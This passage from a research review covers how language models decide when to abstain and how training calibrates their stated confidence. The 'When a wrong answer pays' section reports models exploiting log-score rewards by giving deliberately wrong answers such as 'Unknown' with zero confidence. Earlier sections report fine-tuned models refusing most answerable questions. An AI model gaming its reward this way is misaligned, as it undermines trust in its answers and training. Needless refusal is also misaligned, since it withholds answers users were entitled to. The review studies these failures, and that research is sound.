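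Larger models were more accurate but no better at abstaining, much as Kirichenko and colleagues found. Without the search, thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models and raised it in none. Most of the lost abstentions became denials that the item existed. When Thakur and colleagues relaxed the strict scoring to count denials as abstentions too, the effect of thinking changed but the effect of the search did not.

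They also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. In the clearest case, when both models could use the search, training raised the share of unanswerable questions declined from 35.7% in Qwen2.5-3B to 89.3% in Trust-Align 3B. But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. On the full test it would decline about 268 of the 300 unanswerable questions and about 395 of the 700 answerable ones, so most of its refusals would be unnecessary. A few of the 395 would be reasonable, because the search missed the relevant passage for 9% of answerable questions.

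After the training, all three models declined more of the questions they could not answer, but they also answered fewer of the ones they could. Other models in the study already showed about the same balance between the two, so the training mostly made the models decline more readily and did little to improve their choice of when to decline.

### Announcing a penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that prompts include the penalty for errors, which can help only if models decline more often as the penalty rises.

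Raising the penalty for wrong answers barely changes how often most models decline to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, that a right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only above 99% confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models were usually wrong, they still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

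A simple program can apply the rule for the model by withholding any answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold. For penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Wang and colleagues take such gains as evidence that models have useful confidence estimates but do not act on them. However, all ten models still scored below zero on this exam, so declining every question would have been better. Their stated confidence was evidently too high for the rule to work well.

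In a case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a model that always declines. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes prompts that gave 11 frontier models an "I don't know" option and set penalties of up to 100 points. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that stated thresholds and penalties only partly changed abstention in this and related work.

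Moon's own experiments show how easily researchers can mistake a model's reaction to wording for a reaction to the penalty. The experiments used 12 versions of small open models, saved at different stages of post-training. With the threshold at 0.75, these models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

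A model with fixed beliefs should never decline a question at a low confidence threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Some of the models Moon tested did this, or something equally inconsistent, on up to 40% of questions. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, so poor knowledge of their own confidence can't be the only cause of these failures.

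When the threshold is applied outside the model, raising it never makes the model decline less often, but the result still depends on good confidence estimates. Moon adjusted these estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another that included many obscure facts. At a threshold of 0.75, this method did worse than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain".

### Telling ignorance from reluctance

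Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, made the model guess after it had declined, to test whether it lacked the answer. The model was right to decline if the guess is wrong, but withheld a useful answer if the guess is correct. An abstention rate alone can't distinguish these cases. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones.

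| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

The I-CALM prompt contains a request for a confidence value, the points for each outcome, and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. It did slightly worse than a plain threshold on stated confidence for GPT-5 mini, but better for the other two models in this comparison.

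The simple "I don't know" instruction produced the lowest error rate among the answers given, so it would rank first in a test that measured only that rate. But it also led the model to withhold more than half of the right answers. Part of the improvement is still real, because the model withheld wrong answers much more often than right ones.

Zong and colleagues also varied the announced points. When they raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini still withheld about 47% of its wrong answers, although it should then have answered only when more than 99% sure. When they raised the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40, it withheld 78% of its wrong answers. Declining every question would then have earned the most points, since a right answer earned only 1, but GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of its right answers.

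A low error rate can be misleading if a model rarely answers. When the weaker Llama 3 8B was told to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of the questions. About 12% of those answers were wrong, compared with 68% without that instruction, but it withheld more than 99% of the answers it would have got right.

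## Training models to report their uncertainty

Telling a model in its prompt that errors will be penalized does little to improve its choice of which questions to decline. A developer can instead build the penalty into training by making the reward depend on the model's confidence as well as its answer.

### Confidence under right-or-wrong rewards

Ordinary RLVR rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence as they trained it this way on mathematics. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98,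 but after training it got only 42.5% of the problems right.

Whether calibration got worse depends on the measure. Averaged over five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and ECE, which tends to fall as accuracy rises, fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Ma and colleagues instead rely on "positive calibration error", which covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their printed formula cannot give a value higher than ECE, so they presumably averaged over the overconfident bins alone. AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so confidence became less useful for identifying wrong answers.

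The damage to calibration is easier to see on tasks unlike the training data, where accuracy hardly changes. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On six other tests, the model's average accuracy went from 53.3% to 53.9%, while the ECE of its stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Adding ECE to accuracy suggests that its average stated confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100%.

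In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose a reason why RLVR does not correct token probabilities. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour already present in the model's samples. When they drew 64 reasoned answers per question from three Qwen3 models, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the samples gave the final answer token a probability above 0.99, so there were almost no cautious samples to strengthen.

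They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92 to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of the final token therefore mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, and is a poor measure of whether the reasoning is sound.

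In the same study, supervised fine-tuning gave an ECE of 0.035 to 0.088 on the training tasks, compared with 0.107 to 0.244 for GRPO. However, the supervised models answered without reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

### A reward for accuracy and honest confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it receives

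reward = c − (q − c)²

This is the ordinary RLVR reward minus the squared error used in the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If an answer has a true chance p of being right, its expected reward is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, and the expected reward is then p². Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 40%. If the model states those chances as its confidence, the answers earn 0.49 and 0.16 on average. Claiming 90% confidence in the better answer lowers its expected reward to 0.45, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

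*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects the RLCR reward to the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a program shows an answer only when q is at least a threshold t. A shown answer scores 1 − t if right and −t if wrong, and a withheld answer scores 0. These are the points Kalai and colleagues proposed, multiplied by 1 − t. Integrating the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives qc − q²/2, which is half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore prepares a model for every threshold at once, without a threshold in the prompt.

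In the HotpotQA experiment, the researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They trained models on 20,000 of these questions and, separately, on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with RLVR plus a second language model trained only to judge whether the answers are right. The "New tasks" figures are averages over six other tests for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

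| Training | Accuracy, familiar task | ECE, familiar task | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
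| The same, with a separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| RLCR on mathematics | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR corrected most of the overconfidence on familiar tasks with little loss of accuracy. On new tasks, its ECE was roughly half that of RLVR, but still large at 0.21 to 0.25. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC on new tasks of 0.68 after HotpotQA training, compared with 0.50 for RLVR.

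RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes. Adding the analysis to the model trained on HotpotQA with RLVR lowered its ECE on that task only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

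When the RLCR model gave several mutually exclusive answers to the same HotpotQA question, its confidences in them added up to about 1, as they should. On unfamiliar tests, the confidences were still often inconsistent, adding up to more than 1, though the total was closer to 1 than after RLVR.

### When a wrong answer pays

The squared error is not the only scoring rule that favours honest confidence. The log score, ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, does so too. Adding it to the point for correctness gives an honest model an expected reward of

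p + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Under the log score, an honest model whose best answer has a probability p = 0.5 of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, gets 0. The model would therefore get a higher reward by replacing its best answer with nonsense and reporting zero confidence in it. This happens whenever p is below about 0.648, because the expected loss is then larger than the expected gain from being right. The squared error avoids this problem because an honest model's expected loss is only p(1 − p), which is less than the expected gain p whenever p is above 0.

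In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models learn to exploit such rewards. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on easy and hard questions from a version of HotpotQA with missing sources, and on the easier problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset. When the model's chance of being right is below the value in the last column, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than an attempt to answer correctly.

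| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | A deliberate error pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | never |
| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.648 |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.5 |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | never |

With the log score added to correctness, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about two thirds on easy questions and nine tenths on hard ones. This fits the theory, because hard questions are more often below the break-even point. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The exploit didn't always appear. On the original HotpotQA questions, which had all their sources, the same reward lowered accuracy by only 1 percentage point. Multiplying the log score by about 0.19 lowered the break-even point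 enough to keep accuracy normal on every dataset.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that are highest on average when a model reports its confidence honestly, but that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. One gives a model with stated confidence q a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A wrong answer loses 1.4 points at a confidence of 0.9 and 3.6 at 0.99, compared with 0.81 and 0.98 under RLCR. Across three small models, heavier penalties for overconfidence generally produced less confident models, so a developer could choose whether a model errs toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

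That reward gives no incentive for deliberate errors, yet accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems fell to 33.1%. The theory describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) use the log score without a point for correctness, the reward that brought accuracy to zero in the table. They avoid that failure by generating the answer first and holding it fixed. Training then changes only the confidence that follows, so the model cannot raise its reward by choosing a worse answer. They also keep q slightly away from 0 and 1, where the logarithm could become infinite.

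Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions lowered its ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, so the method did not improve the model's answers. Damani and colleagues warn that optimising calibration alone can teach a model to give wrong answers deliberately, but these results show that this can be avoided.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions it stayed at about 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639.

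### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward such as RLCR's can hold back accuracy during training, even though its optimum favours the most likely answer. If an overconfident model's more confident outputs also tend to be more accurate, improving accuracy and reducing average confidence push the model's parameters in opposing directions, because the first makes those outputs more probable and the second makes them less probable.

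Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), trains both abilities in one run but keeps their rewards apart. The tokens of the reasoning and answer receive the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The tokens of the stated confidence receive

confidence reward = −|q − (λ × group accuracy + (1 − λ) × c)|

Group accuracy is the share of a question's sampled answers that are correct, and λ sets its weight in the target. If six of eight answers are correct and λ = 0.5, the target is 0.875 for a correct answer and 0.375 for an incorrect one.

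*CALIBER* (2026) explains that group accuracy suits a confidence stated before the model answers, because it estimates the chance of solving the question. The correctness of the single answer suits a confidence stated afterwards, as in DCPO. However, one right-or-wrong outcome is a noisier signal than the group average, so mixing the two targets is a compromise.

The table gives averages over five mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B when asked to state its confidence.

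| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR and slightly better calibrated. RLCR's combined reward, which Ma and colleagues blame for its lower accuracy, explains only part of the gap. The GRPO model scored 60.4% when it did not have to state a confidence and 57.4% when it did, so asking for a confidence apparently lowered its accuracy by 3 points. When both models had to state a confidence, RLCR scored less than 1 point below GRPO on average, though it scored 7 points below on AIME 2024. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, accuracy was 26.7% for RLCR, 32.0% for GRPO and 31.4% for DCPO.

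DCPO's confidence reward uses absolute error, which does not always favour honest confidence estimates. In the example with six right answers out of eight, a model that cannot tell which of its answers are right does best by stating 0.875 every time, rather than its actual accuracy of 0.75. A squared error with the same targets would favour 0.75. Using group accuracy alone as the target would also remove this bias, but in the experiments it raised average ECE to 0.209. DCPO's measured calibration is good, but the theory does not fully explain why.

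All of these methods also depend on the confidence values a model already produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that untrained models use only a few points on the scale, and that reinforcement learning gives feedback only on values the model samples. If a model never writes "60%", no reward can make that value more common. This may be why Ma and colleagues found that their RLCR model's confidence values clustered near the ends of the scale.

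### Learning when to abstain

A reward can also directly train a model to decide whether to answer, without asking it to state its confidence as a number. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows that the result can be crude. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on school mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. Before training, 70.1% of its answers were right, so answering would earn the same average reward as "I don't know" at λ = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

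With a quarter of that penalty, the model declined at most 3% of new problems after 100 training steps. With four times that penalty, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At this higher penalty, answering is worthwhile if confidence exceeds about 90%, so the model should have answered many of those problems. It had learned one response for the whole dataset instead of judging each question.

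Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of training with a separate answer selector in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They used Qwen3-14B and trivia questions. A right answer scored 1 − t, an error −t and "IDK" 0, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. They trained four versions by reinforcement learning, with three random seeds each.

The selector is a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained on 8,000 answers to judge whether each is right. It leaves the model's answers unchanged. The researchers used 500 further questions to adjust its probabilities, then withheld every answer whose probability of being right was at or below the threshold. Another filter, which took less compute, did the same with the original model's own P(True).

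The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning did not use. NQ-Open is another set of factual questions, which none of the methods used for training.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Errors among answers | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Errors among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
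| Best version trained by reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Filter using P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.043 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious than the prompt alone did, but none of the four versions scored higher on TriviaQA than the simple filter. Differences between the versions varied so much from seed to seed that it is unclear which training changes helped. The selector did better than the filter with every seed, and its three runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 for the 12 reinforcement learning runs. On NQ-Open, all the methods scored below a program that declines every question.

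Part of the difficulty comes from how the training compares samples. Suppose the model answers a question eight times without writing "IDK". Raising t from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers all eight rewards by 0.3, whether the answers are right or wrong. The algorithm only compares the rewards with each other, so the 0.3 cancels out and the higher penalty has no effect. The model can learn from the penalty only on questions where it sometimes answers and sometimes declines. Terven and colleagues do not claim that this caused the uneven results, and their training used only 504 questions.

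### What trained confidence follows on new questions

Calibration training usually works best on questions similar to those used in training. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer studied what models learn from it in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026). They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of training. They used supervised training with a small output layer, much like P(IK), not reinforcement learning.

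Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73. The researchers then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers, defined as

consistency = 1 − entropy / ln(number of options)

Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option. For probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, accuracy on that question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but consistency is about 0.88 in both cases.

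When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on arithmetic, its predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The arithmetic test was close to the training data because its difficulty level lay between levels used in training, while the medical test covered different specialities from the training data. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their results on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency instead. Across individual questions, predictions also followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training set.

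Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns from many training questions how well it does on particular subjects, as an outside observer could. This knowledge helps only on questions similar to those in training. They suggest that the model also learns to judge how likely it is to be right from how strongly it favours one answer, which it can do for any question. This is often a good guide, because a capable model that strongly favours one answer is usually right.

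Training a model to report its uncertainty fails when the model has learned something false. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, the model may favour it as strongly as a fact, so the strength of its preference doesn't distinguish the two. Qwen3.5-9B greatly overestimated its accuracy on many of the medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

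Checking whether several sampled answers agree can also miss a substantial share of a model's errors. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared answers to 100 trivia questions with three further samples each. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight, though these numbers are small.

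Yax and colleagues tested small models that answered without written reasoning, so their findings may not hold for RLCR, where the model states its confidence after analysing an answer. The findings would be consistent with the rise in RLCR's ECE from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on new tasks. A direct test would compare RLCR's stated confidence on new tasks with both accuracy and consistency.

### The need for answers that software can check

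Every reward based on c requires judging whether an answer is right. This is easy in mathematics, trivia and code with tests, but the judgement can still be wrong. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed answer. A person reviewed 62 responses marked as errors, using labels suggested by ChatGPT, and found that 40 were right. The sample was not random, so it doesn't give the overall error rate. Training on such judgements would teach a model to doubt correct answers that are worded unusually.

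Ordinary preference data doesn't record whether an answer is correct. PPO-M and PPO-C instead use preference labels or reward-model scores, but in the trivia experiment by Bani-Harouni and colleagues their ECEs were 0.326 and 0.361, compared with 0.023 for the log score.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that their method could also use verdicts from a language-model judge or a reward model, which would extend it to essays and advice. The stated confidence would then estimate the chance of approval. If a judge approved 80% of a model's medical explanations but only 60% were correct, the confidence that maximises this reward would average 80%. The model would be overconfident by 20 percentage points, yet it would appear perfectly calibrated when measured against the judge's verdicts.
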